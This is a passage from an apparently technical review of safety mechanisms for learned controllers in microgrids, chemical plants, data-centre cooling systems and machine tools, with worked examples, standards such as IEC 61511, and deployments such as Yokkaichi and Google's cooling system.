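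The study claims "100%" stability, but this guarantee depends on the classifier, which classified 99.64% of validation points correctly, or all but about one in 280. Errors may be more common in use, because the filter moves commands to the edge of the stable region, where the classifier has the least margin for error. The training data were also sparse in reactive current, which was sampled only every 10 amps. Requiring higher confidence from the classifier would add some margin.

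Battery control must also respect the state of charge, the stored energy as a fraction of capacity. Discharging at power P for a time t lowers it by

P × t / (efficiency × capacity)

Suppose a 100 kWh battery must not fall below 10% charge, and its droop backup may have to deliver 50 kW for ten minutes until a diesel generator can take over. At 95% efficiency, that uses 8.8 kWh. The lower limit of the recoverable set is therefore 18.8% charge, and the learned controller must stop discharging the battery at that level rather than at 10%. The battery also needs spare capacity at the top so that the backup can absorb power when the frequency is high.

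Lithium-ion batteries must also stay within a temperature range, because the cells can catch fire if they overheat and are damaged if charged when too cold. A separate battery management system normally measures cell temperatures and voltages and disconnects the battery if one leaves its permitted range. This protects the battery but may black out an islanded microgrid that depends on it, so a learned controller needs to reduce power before the disconnection limit. Liu and colleagues constrain charge, power, voltage and current but not temperature, so a command that passes their filter could still overheat the cells.

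### Many safe devices on one network

Engineers can limit a single device in several ways. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) adds a filter that caps an inverter's current, and *Decentralized Safety-Critical Control of Resilient DC Microgrids with Large-Signal Stability Guarantees* (2025) proposes local voltage and current limits for converters on a direct-current network. But a proof for one device usually depends on assumptions about the rest of the network, which other devices can violate.

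Several inverters can make the voltage unstable together even if each is stable on its own. Suppose an inverter measures a voltage error at each step and removes 30% of it by the next. Alone, it is stable because the error shrinks to 0.7 of its previous size each time. If n identical inverters all respond to the same measurement, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.3n. With six inverters the factor is −0.8, so the voltage overshoots but settles. With seven it is −1.1, so an error of 1% becomes −1.1%, then 1.21%, and continues to grow even though every inverter is working as designed.

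Under IEEE 1547, any change from the default frequency-droop settings needs approval from the regional reliability coordinator, who has to consider oscillations across the system. Droop has a fixed strength that engineers can add up across a network. A learned controller complicates the review because the strength of its response may vary from one state to another.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese designed a safety filter for networks with many inverters. Each inverter's filter uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. This approximates an ideal filter that calculates all the inverters' commands together, which requires data from the whole network because the frequency at each inverter depends on generators and power flows elsewhere. In tests on a standard 39-bus network with a sudden demand increase of 525 MW, local filters on five or seven inverters kept the frequency at every inverter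 within 0.07 Hz of its nominal value.

When two inverters reached their maximum power, the frequency at one of them fell below the limit. The researchers saw no violations with filter time constants up to about 12 milliseconds, but slower filters allowed them. Violations began at shorter delays in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model used for the design, so a proof based on the simplified model could overestimate the safe delay. All the tests were simulations.

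Designers can avoid relying on separate proofs by setting conditions for every controller that make the whole network stable. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) build such conditions into neural voltage controllers in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*. Communication between the controllers allows the conditions to be less restrictive, and it improved performance in a simulation of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego. The guarantee covers only the stability of voltage control, so other protection has to handle matters such as battery charge and temperature.

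Backup systems can also interact with one another. If many inverters run copies of the same learned controller, one unusual disturbance may make all their monitors switch to droop control at nearly the same time. Each monitor may have checked that its own switch is safe, but none predicted the new disturbance caused by the combined change in output. Damare and colleagues certified one solar inverter and left networks of microgrids for later work. Kamal and colleagues tested two learned controllers together but proved stability only for one. None of these studies proves that a group of learned controllers, each with its own backup, will stay within limits when several run out of power or switch at once.

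## Chemical plants and cooling systems

A microgrid can go outside its operating limits in a tenth of a second, whereas a distillation column or a building's cooling system usually takes minutes or hours. Operators and conventional controllers therefore have time to take over from a learned controller, and companies have been more willing to let learned controllers run the equipment. Several in this section have operated real plants in closed loop for weeks or longer.

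### Layers of protection

Process plants turn raw materials into products such as fuel, plastics and medicines. Engineers protect them with layers of safeguards, each meant to act only if the earlier layers have not solved the problem. For example, a vessel might normally run at a pressure of 8 bar and be able to withstand 12 bar safely.

| Pressure | Layer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bar | Basic control | A controller adjusts a valve to hold the pressure steady |
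| 9.5 bar | Alarm | An operator looks for the cause and corrects it |
| 11 bar | Safety instrumented system | Separate equipment trips the plant by shutting off the feed and the heat |
| 12 bar | Relief valve | A spring-loaded valve opens and releases gas to a flare or a collection tank |

Most of a plant's basic controllers use PID control, a fixed formula that responds to the size of an error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A plant may have hundreds of these controllers, which run on a network of computers called a distributed control system. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to choose the controllers' set points. A learned controller can also choose set points, or it can move the valves directly.

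The layers of protection give operators time to respond. If a disturbance raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, the pressure takes 15 minutes to rise from 8 bar to the alarm at 9.5 bar, and the operator then has another 15 minutes before the trip at 11 bar. If a learned controller saves energy by running the vessel at 9.3 bar, the same disturbance sets off the alarm after two minutes, and small disturbances that used to fade unnoticed now require an operator's attention.

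### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. It requires the company to identify the plant's hazards, decide how much each protection layer must reduce the risk, and give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). The company must then specify what each function does, test it at regular intervals and assess any modification before making it.

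The most important rule for learned controllers is the separation of control from safety. Unless the basic control system meets the standard, it must be separate enough that its faults cannot compromise the safety instrumented system. If a sensor failure could make the basic control system cause a dangerous situation, the safety function may share that sensor only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

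The standard also limits how much a company may rely on basic control. When calculating risk, the company may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous situations less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. If it counts the control system as a protective layer, it may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. These limits apply however well the controller has performed. To use the figure of once in 11 years for a learned controller, the company still needs evidence that the controller will not cause dangerous situations more often than that.

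### Why plants avoid trips

A trip stops production, and the plant may need hours or days to make saleable product again. Equipment cools and contracts, material can solidify in pipes, and operators may have to burn off gas. During the restart, the plant passes through conditions that staff rarely see and that its normal controls may not handle.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 happened during a restart after maintenance. Workers overfilled a distillation column while a faulty level gauge showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The relief valves opened, but liquid overwhelmed the vent system they emptied into. The escaping fuel ignited and killed 15 people.

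Unnecessary shutdowns add risk as well as cost, so engineers prefer to return a plant to conventional control long before the safety instrumented system has to act. In a data centre, returning to conventional control is the only sensible first response, because the servers keep producing heat and switching off the cooling would damage them. The backup usually has to provide more cooling.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

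The best-known learned controller in a chemical plant runs part of a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column heats a mixture so that substances with lower boiling points evaporate first. It separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. ENEOS Materials took over the plant from JSR in April 2022.

The controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm developed by the control-systems company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) describes earlier tests on a set of three water tanks and a simulated chemical plant.

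At Yokkaichi, FKDPP controls two valves to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. PID and advanced process control had not achieved this, partly because rain and snow could suddenly change the air temperature, so operators set the valves by hand. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, the column already made good product most of the time, but it had brief upsets and depended on each operator's skill.

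The companies introduced the controller in stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and FKDPP trained on it.
2. They compared its commands with past operating data, including records of earlier problems, and then with live data.
3. Operators entered the recommended valve positions themselves, so the controller ran in advisory mode.
4. The controller moved the valves directly, with the plant's existing protection still in place.

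That protection included interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and an emergency shutdown system. The companies also planned how staff would respond if the learned controller malfunctioned.

The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The plant then shut down for maintenance, after which the trial resumed, lasting almost a year in total. In March 2023, the companies announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa's undated case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes the controller as still in everyday use, with the level kept within 5% of its target. The staff hoped to narrow this margin to 2%.

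The main reported gain is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure may not apply to all the steam the column uses, let alone the plant. The companies also report that every product met its specification and that the controller coped with air temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. All these figures come from the vendor and its customer.

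The 2023 announcement and the case study differ on what happened after the maintenance shutdown. The announcement says the same control model remained in use even though workers had modified the plant in the meantime, and presents this as evidence of robustness. The case study says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Both could be true if the old model still worked and the engineers chose to improve it, but the published evidence does not show how well an unchanged model handled the modified plant.

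The trial was also too short to provide much evidence about rare failures. By the calculation for clean records in the section on certification, 840 hours without a dangerous event are consistent with a rate as high as one every 280 hours, or about every 12 days. A clean year is consistent with as many as three events a year. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour would take 300,000 clean hours, or 34 years. The companies do not report how often alarms sounded, interlocks acted or operators took over, which would be more informative than the absence of accidents.

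Staff told Yokogawa that they had not worried about safety because they could stop the learned controller and return to normal operation. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not considered. Their willingness to ask is a good sign, but operators who have to phone for permission are slow to intervene.

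Operators had normally controlled these two valves by hand, because conventional automation could not. The column's backup controller is therefore probably a person, unlike in a standard Simplex design. This suits a column that changes slowly, provided operators stay practiced enough to do the job. If they fail, the safety instrumented system can still shut down the plant, but it does not keep the column producing.

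Both announcements call the project a world first. The 2022 claim was based on Yokogawa's own survey, and the 2023 claim on research by the firm IoT Analytics into publicly available information. Neither could rule out an earlier project that a plant's owner had not made public.

### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa's next major project covers more of a plant. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that several coordinated FKDPP controllers were running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Control Global, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, 2025). They control the removal of acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. A liquid containing amines absorbs the acid gases, and steam then heats the liquid to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it.

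*Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. These are vendor figures too. Amine use can be cut only to a limit, because too little amine leaves toxic hydrogen sulphide in the gas. A full account of the gains would need to include the purity of the treated gas, both on average and during disturbances.

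According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the companies trained and checked the system on a simulator before introducing it in three phases. They also connected it to the existing plant's safety functions. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement. The announcement gives no results on whether the controllers could together overreact to a disturbance, as several inverters on one network can.

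### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's machine-learning system for cooling at first only made recommendations. DeepMind (2016), Google's AI laboratory, reported that these had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a later paper criticised this figure because it had not been peer reviewed and others could not reproduce it.

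Operators found the recommendations useful but laborious to carry out, so Google let the software control the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeated every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
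3. The software discarded actions that it had low confidence in or that broke the operators' safety limits, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checked the action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

Google published eight safety measures, which together make up an unusually complete backup system.

| Measure | Purpose |
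|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Rejects actions whose effects are hard to predict |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again on site |
| Continuous monitoring | Detects violations of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state after a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the cooling when the learned controller does not |
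| Constant communication | Links the cloud software to the equipment |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule any action or leave AI control |

The on-site check is especially valuable because it still works if the cloud software has a bug or an intruder takes control of it. It gives less protection against a faulty sensor if both checks use the same reading. The published account does not state whether the checks shared readings, how the software calculated its confidence or how often each measure took effect.

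Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data. Because the comparison was with past performance, other changes at the sites may have contributed. Google had restricted the controller to a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings for reliability.

It is unclear whether this system still runs. Google's 2026 review of its environmental work, *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, by Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, covers efficient software, hardware and cooling methods in its data-centre sections but does not mention learned control of cooling.

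*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been predictive control. A later paper by Google and DeepMind describes the algorithm as reinforcement learning and uses a similar one. The distinction has little effect on safety, since in either case neural networks trained on data determine the equipment's actions.

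### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the details missing from the 2018 account. The team worked with Trane, a building-equipment company, to test a learned controller at a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller ran the chillers, large refrigeration machines that cool water for a building's air conditioning. Its 12 commands set the water temperatures, flow and pressure, and the number of chillers running.

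Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's conventional rules ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers discarded the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count toward the other's results. They compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller saved 9% at the university and 13% at the complex. This trial design provides stronger evidence than a comparison with past years, and Trane had tuned its rules before the trials began.

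The controller had to satisfy 59 limits on its commands and 24 on future measurements, such as water temperature. Software can enforce the first kind exactly by discarding any command outside the limits. For the second kind, it has to predict what the plant will do. Ten neural networks each made a prediction, and the software accepted a command only if

average prediction + spread ≤ limit

The spread is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C) and the average prediction is 44.2°F. With a spread of 0.5°F, the average plus the spread is 44.7°F and the command passes, but with a spread of 1°F the sum is 45.2°F and the command fails.

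This margin is suitable for comfort but too small for a safety function. Even if the spread measured the prediction error perfectly and the errors followed a normal distribution, a command that barely passed would violate the limit about 16% of the time. The ten networks could also make the same error, because they were trained on the same data. Luo and colleagues accepted small violations, and the conventional rules sometimes violated the same limits.

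An early version shows how a prediction-based check can fail. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so the historical data contained little evidence of what changing them would do. The networks learned to predict from the weather and other conditions alone, without using the commands. Their predictions matched the historical data well, but the check would have approved almost every command or almost none. The team found the fault by changing one command at a time in the software and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect.

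The system retrained every day and deliberately tried a less certain command in 5% of cycles, or about 14 times a day. Because of the daily retraining, a certificate for one version of the networks would not have covered the next day's version. The building's own control system provided the protection by checking each command, which it could change before passing it to the equipment.

That control system ran Trane's rules by default, and an operator had to turn a switch to let the learned controller take over. Control returned to the rules automatically if a violation exceeded the tolerated amount or the software found no permitted command. The second case occurred because some of the 59 limits contradicted one another in ways nobody had noticed. The fallback was latched, so the learned controller then stayed off until an operator turned the switch again.

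### Bounded set points

A bounded set point has limits that the learned controller cannot exceed, and often a maximum rate of change. The local control system enforces both. At one of Trane's sites, for example, the software could only choose chiller temperatures between 40 and 52°F (4.4 to 11.1°C).

Suppose conventional rules keep a building's chilled water at 7°C. The operators let a learned controller choose any set point from 6 to 10°C and change it by at most 0.5°C every five minutes. If a fault makes the controller output 15°C, the set point rises in six steps and stops at 10°C. The last step comes at least 25 minutes after the first, which gives the monitor and the staff time to respond.

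The bounds make the system safe only if the plant can tolerate every value between them. If 10°C water is adequate on a mild day but not on the hottest day of the year, the upper limit has to change with the weather. The Trane range had this weakness. In one example, it allowed chiller settings up to 52°F, although the water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F. The range prevented absurd commands, but the system relied on its predictions to keep the water cold enough.

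### Smooth transfer

When the conventional controller takes over from the learned controller, it can cause a disturbance if its first command is very different from the learned controller's last one. Bumpless transfer avoids this by making the two commands equal at the handover.

A common form of conventional control uses the formula

command = K × error + I

Here K is a constant, and I is a stored value that grows while the error is positive. Suppose the command sets how far a chilled-water valve opens, the room is 1.5°C too warm and K is 2 percentage points per degree. The learned controller has the valve at 60%. If I is still 32 from the last time the conventional controller ran, that controller's first command after taking over is 2 × 1.5 + 32 = 35%. The valve closes by 25 percentage points even though the room is too warm.

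To make the transfer smooth, the control system first sets

I = 60 − 2 × 1.5 = 57

The first command is then 60%, and the valve opens gradually from there as I grows.

A smooth transfer also preserves a bad command. If the learned controller had left the valve at 10%, the backup would start at 10%. With a typical setting, the integral term (I) might grow by a tenth of K × error each minute, which is 0.3 percentage points. At that rate the valve would take almost three hours to reach 60%, although it would open faster as the room warmed. A lower bound on the valve opening, say 40%, limits the problem. The backup also needs an emergency response that skips the smooth transfer and opens the valve fully.

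### Learned cooling since 2018

Meta has also used a learned cooling controller in working data centres since 2021. It chooses a single set point, the amount of air that fans supply to the servers. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a pilot region used 20% less fan energy and 4% less water on average, with temperatures always within limits. The company was then extending the method to more of its existing data centres.

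Meta trained the airflow controller in a simulator, and conventional loops still control temperature and humidity. The account omits what would trigger a return to conventional airflow control, so outsiders cannot judge the backup.

Small changes in airflow can save a lot of energy, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Under that rule, running the fans about 7% slower cuts their power use by about 20%. A learned controller can therefore be useful even within fairly narrow bounds.

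In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a large commercial data centre in China entirely on past operating data, without a simulator. It set the fan speeds and water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms. The operator at first let it control only four of the 11 units in a room, then six and finally all of them.

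The experiments ran for more than 2,000 hours in total during 2024, with no reported violations of the temperature limits. The longest continuous test described in detail lasted 14 days and covered four units. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy was 14% to 21% lower than under PID control. The largest reductions in the two rooms were 21%, in a 24-hour run, and 20%, in a 55-hour run.

These percentages cover the units in the server rooms but not the chillers that supply their cold water. In the second room, the units' consumption fell from about 6% of the servers' energy to just under 5%. The learned controller also tended to run the fans slower and open the water valves slightly more, which can shift some of the work to the chillers. The saving for the whole building could therefore be smaller.

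Zhan and colleagues compared several methods on a 22-server test system with a stricter temperature limit. Two other learned controllers used little energy but often exceeded the limit. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews work in which correcting a controller's actions afterwards reduced temperature violations far more than adjusting its reward.

Liquid cooling is spreading in AI data centres, where the heat from a rack of processors can change abruptly. Phaidra, a company founded in 2019 by former Google, DeepMind and Trane engineers, sells learned control for such systems. It announced a collaboration with the cloud company CoreWeave in March 2026, according to Phaidra's *News & announcements*. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management* reports that, in live tests, its system reduced temperature overshoot after sudden load increases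 by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID control. CoreWeave was extending the system to more of its liquid-cooled equipment.

These vendor figures measure temperature control rather than energy use. The investment research firm Sacra describes Phaidra's backup as fixed limits, a manual override and an automatic return to the original controls if the network connection fails or sensors drift. It also describes a period in shadow mode, when the software calculates commands from live data but they are not carried out.

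The plan in *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulation benchmark for liquid cooling, also includes shadow mode. After simulation and hardware tests, the controller would run in shadow mode and then take supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the cooling system. Shadow mode reveals odd commands before they can do damage, but it cannot show how the plant would respond to them, because the existing controller is still running the plant.

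The savings from these systems are hard to compare because Google compared its system with past performance, Trane's trials alternated days, and Meta reported only fan energy. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

### Failures that develop slowly

Chemical plants and cooling systems respond slowly, which gives a backup controller more time to act but can also hide a problem until the backup can do little to correct it.

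Sensors drift over months. Luo and colleagues found that a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47°F, so that the main thermometer read 45°F, the limit. This saved energy and was correct if the chiller's thermometer was wrong. But if a technician then recalibrated it, the same command would produce water at 47°F until the controller adapted.

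If the main thermometer was wrong instead, the water was already at 47°F while every check showed it within limits. A controller rewarded for saving energy will tend to use up any margin that a sensor error appears to create, so the monitor needs an independent reading. The researchers could compare the two thermometers when only one chiller was running, because both should then have shown almost the same temperature.

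Equipment becomes fouled as minerals, dirt and biological growth coat its surfaces. A chiller loses capacity over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once, so a model trained before the cleaning is then wrong. Fouling also weakens the backup. Suppose the servers produce 900 kW of heat and the conventional controller can call on 1,000 kW of cooling when the equipment is clean. If fouling cuts capacity to 850 kW, the room will keep warming even with the backup running everything at full power. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the recoverable set as equipment ages.

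A change in feedstock, the raw material entering the plant, can be harder to notice. Suppose a column receives 100 tonnes an hour of a mixture that is half substance A, and the controller draws off 50 tonnes an hour as product. If the share of A falls to 45%, at least 5 of those 50 tonnes, or 10%, must be impurities. The liquid level could stay on target throughout, so a monitor also needs a measurement of composition. Yokogawa lists major changes in material composition among the weaknesses of conventional advanced control, but its accounts of the Yokkaichi trial describe no test of FKDPP on a changed feed.

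Delay makes all these problems worse. Suppose a change in heating takes two hours to affect the purity measured at a column's outlet. The impurity must stay below 1% and is rising by 0.1 percentage points an hour. If the monitor switches to the backup controller only when the reading reaches 1%, the impurity will reach 1.2% before any correction takes effect, so the monitor has to switch at 0.8%. If a lower flow lengthens the delay to four hours, the monitor has to switch at 0.6%.

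Luo and colleagues dealt with the longest delays by giving the learned controller fewer decisions. Its networks covered only the next 15 minutes, but the chillers could not turn on or off more than once every two hours. Switching one off too early could therefore leave the building short of cooling long after that period. The team used hand-written rules to choose the number of chillers and the networks to choose the other settings. They kept conventional control for the order in which the chillers started, because that order had effects lasting weeks.

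Running a furnace slightly too hot can deposit carbon in its tubes or speed up corrosion for months without triggering an alarm. The learned controller's reward may stay high during this time because it includes fuel savings but not later repairs. Engineers can set separate limits to control this damage, such as a maximum number of hours above a certain temperature, and inspect the equipment on a schedule that does not depend on the controller's data.

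## Machine tools and production lines

Most factory machines work in cycles, unlike a distillation column, which can run for months without a break. A grinding machine clamps a part, grinds it, releases it and starts on the next. An injection moulding machine forces molten plastic into a mould, waits for it to cool and ejects the part. Between cycles, software can learn from measurements of the finished part and choose new settings for the next one. A conventional controller then runs the machine during the cycle.

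Most mistakes ruin a part or break a tool, but a few injure someone, because the machines have fast spindles, heavy moving axes and hot material.

### Logic controllers and interlocks

A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, runs most of these machines. It repeatedly reads switches and sensors, works through its program and sets its outputs, often every few milliseconds. Much of the program consists of interlocks. A milling machine's spindle, for example, may start only if the guard door is closed, a clamp holds the part and coolant is flowing. Another interlock keeps the door locked until the spindle has stopped turning. Interlocks that protect people usually run on separate safety-rated hardware.

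The PLC also tracks the machine's state. Some production lines use PackML, which the OPC Foundation describes as a standard state-based model for automated machines. Its states include idle, execute, held and aborted, and a machine that has aborted cannot return to production until someone clears and resets it.

Learned software normally works above the PLC. It chooses values such as the feed rate (the speed at which the tool and the part move into each other), and the PLC accepts only those within a fixed range, as with the bounded set points in cooling systems. The software can still ruin a part by choosing a bad value, but it cannot unlock the door.

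### Limits for parts and limits for people

The same measurement can have one limit that protects the part and another that protects people. Maier, Rupenyan and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Optimizing Grinding Machines using Gaussian Process Models and Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, ground tungsten carbide cutting inserts while optical fibres inside the wheel measured the temperature at the point of contact. The roughness had to stay below 230 nanometres. The temperature had to stay below 585°C, because hotter grinding burns the surface of the part. At still higher temperatures, the grinding oil can catch fire and endanger people.

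The 585°C limit was therefore a quality limit that also left some margin against fire. The researchers had not calibrated the sensor, so its readings could be compared with one another but did not show how large that margin was in true degrees. A factory might accept burning one part in a hundred, but it can't accept a fire, so fire protection has to be independent of the learned software.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

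Bayesian optimisation is the main learning method for these machines because it needs few trials. Each trial runs the machine with one combination of settings, x. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, then estimates how the machine would perform with every other combination. Each estimate consists of a prediction, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which grows with distance from earlier trials.

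The safe version restricts what the software may try. For every quantity with a limit, the pessimistic estimate has to respect that limit:

μ_j(x) + β × σ_j(x) ≤ L_j for every constraint j

Here L_j is the limit on quantity j, and a larger β makes the software more cautious. The best-known algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt, dates from 2015 and needs at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe. As Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, set it out, the software repeats these steps:

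1. It updates the model with the latest measurements.
2. It recalculates the safe set, which contains every setting that passes the rule.
3. Within the safe set, it finds the settings that might be the best and those whose trial might enlarge the set.
4. It tries whichever of these has the most uncertain result.

Suppose a grinding temperature must stay below 600°C, and the only measurement so far is 500°C at a feed rate of 10 mm/min. Before seeing any data, the model assumed 550°C everywhere, with a standard deviation of 40°C. Its length scale, the distance over which it expects temperatures to be similar, is 10 mm/min. For a feed rate d mm/min away from the measured one, a common version of the model calculates a similarity s and then the two estimates:

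s = exp(−d²/(2 × 10²)), μ = 550 − 50s, σ = 40 × √(1 − s²)

At 20 mm/min, s is 0.607, so μ is 519.7°C and σ is 31.8°C. With β = 2, the pessimistic estimate is 583°C, and the software may try this setting. Suppose it does and measures 540°C.

| Feed rate | Pessimistic estimate before the trial | Pessimistic estimate after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm/min | 583°C, allowed | 540°C, measured |
| 25 mm/min | 609°C, not allowed | 587°C, allowed |
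| 30 mm/min | 622°C, not allowed | 619°C, not allowed |

The trial has added 25 mm/min to the safe set. With β = 3, the estimate at 20 mm/min would have been 615°C, and the software would have had to start with a smaller step.

The length scale matters just as much. If the engineers had set it to 20 mm/min, the estimate at 30 mm/min would have been 583°C from the start, and the software could have tripled the feed rate after one measurement. If the true temperature at that rate was 620°C, the trial would have exceeded the limit.

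Mathematicians have derived values of β that keep every trial safe with high probability, but these values are often very conservative and depend on choosing the right model, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026). Most practical projects instead set β to 2 or 3, which often voids the guarantee, although it may still make the software cautious. The review cites one project in which badly chosen model settings led to violations. A newer variant needs only upper bounds on the noise and on how steeply the measured quantity can change, but engineers have to find those bounds.

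Even a perfect model would not make the method suitable for protecting people. A setting that only just passes with β = 3 has about a 0.13% chance of breaking the limit. Ten such trials an hour would give 0.013 expected violations an hour, more than 10,000 times the PL d ceiling for dangerous failures. Many trials would be well inside the limit, but the algorithm is designed to explore near it.

### Experiments on grinding machines and drives

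Many factory experiments use a weaker method, constrained Bayesian optimisation, in which only the final setting has to meet the limits. The software multiplies each setting's expected improvement by the probability that the setting meets every limit, so it may try a promising setting that has a substantial chance of breaking one. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) points out that most optimisers for manufacturing search for good permitted settings this way and do not guarantee that each trial is safe.

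Maier and colleagues used the constrained method on their grinding machine. Each trial started with a freshly sharpened wheel and continued until the temperature passed the limit or the wheel had ground eight inserts. The software reached its final settings after 12 trials. The first two trials used random settings and broke the limits, and some later trials also broke them. With the best settings, the wheel ground seven and a half inserts before it needed sharpening again.

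The researchers also calculated how the best predicted cost depends on the confidence required for each limit.

| Required confidence | Cost per insert (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 |
| 84.1% | 0.83 |
| 97.7% | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 1.08 |

Raising the confidence from 50% to 99.9% makes each insert 38% more expensive, so a maker of disposable products might choose a lower confidence than an aircraft supplier would.

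In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020) tuned two gains in the drive that moves one axis of a grinding machine. The gains set how strongly the drive responds to errors in position and speed. If the gains are too high, the axis vibrates.

The first comparison was in simulation, with 50 trials per run. SafeOpt broke the overshoot limit a median of five times when the software fitted the model's settings to the data, compared with once for the constrained method. Although SafeOpt is meant to be safer, it did worse because it kept testing the edge of the safe set. With more cautious model settings, SafeOpt had a median of zero violations but improved more slowly.

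For the real machine, the team chose the constrained method and added conventional protection. They raised each gain until vibration reached a threshold, then capped the gain at 75% of that critical value. They also penalized settings close to the critical values, because the best setting without the penalty lay at the edge of the permitted range, where the extra forces of grinding could have made the machine unstable. Tuning took 46 experiments, 26 of them to find the critical gains. One measure of overshoot fell by half, and overall performance improved by more than 20%.

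Zagorowska and colleagues later tuned four gains on a precision motion stage, which positions objects with an error of less than a micrometre. They used SafeOpt with β = 3 and replaced its slow search through a fixed grid of settings with a faster search method.

| Method | Average position error (relative units) | Tuning time |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's automatic tuner | 52.6 | 2 minutes |
| GoOSE, another safe learning method | 31.7 | 18 minutes |
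| SafeOpt with the faster search | 23.3 | 37 minutes |

The error was less than half that of the built-in tuner. The comparison covered accuracy and time but not how often a trial broke a limit.

Tuning several control loops together is harder than tuning one, because the loops affect one another and there are more combinations of settings to explore. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that a single trial may take minutes and stress the hardware, so a tuning method has to be safe and use few trials.

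### Injection moulding and recent work

Bayesian optimisation has been tested on a real industrial injection moulding process, to improve quality and speed rather than safety. In *Single and Multi-Objective Real-Time Optimisation of an Industrial Injection Moulding Process*, Kariminejad, Tormey and colleagues (2024) measured the temperature difference between a hot spot and a typical point in the part, since uneven cooling leads to shrinkage. Bayesian optimisation needed 16 experiments to minimise this difference and 22 to balance it against cycle time, compared with 33 for standard methods.

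*Model-Guided Local Bayesian Optimization for Tuning of Interpretable Controllers in Injection Molding* (Ahlers, Göllinger and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach to controlling mould pressure. The software starts with a simple controller and searches only near the best settings found so far, choosing those with the best pessimistic estimate of performance. It calculates the next settings while the plastic cools. In simulations of three controllers, each tuned in 50 runs of 20 trials, performance was never worse than with the starting settings.

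That is useful in a factory, where operators may switch off software that keeps making the machine perform worse. But the method only tries to minimise the pessimistic estimate and doesn't require every trial to keep it within a limit. The team suggests adding a limit on pressure overshoot, among other extensions, and has not yet tested the method on real machines.

The 2025 fuselage study applies the stricter rule to actuators that push a section of aircraft fuselage into shape. Every trial has to satisfy the Tsai-Wu criterion, a formula for predicting when a composite material will fail. This protects an expensive part, but workers near the actuators would still need separate protection.

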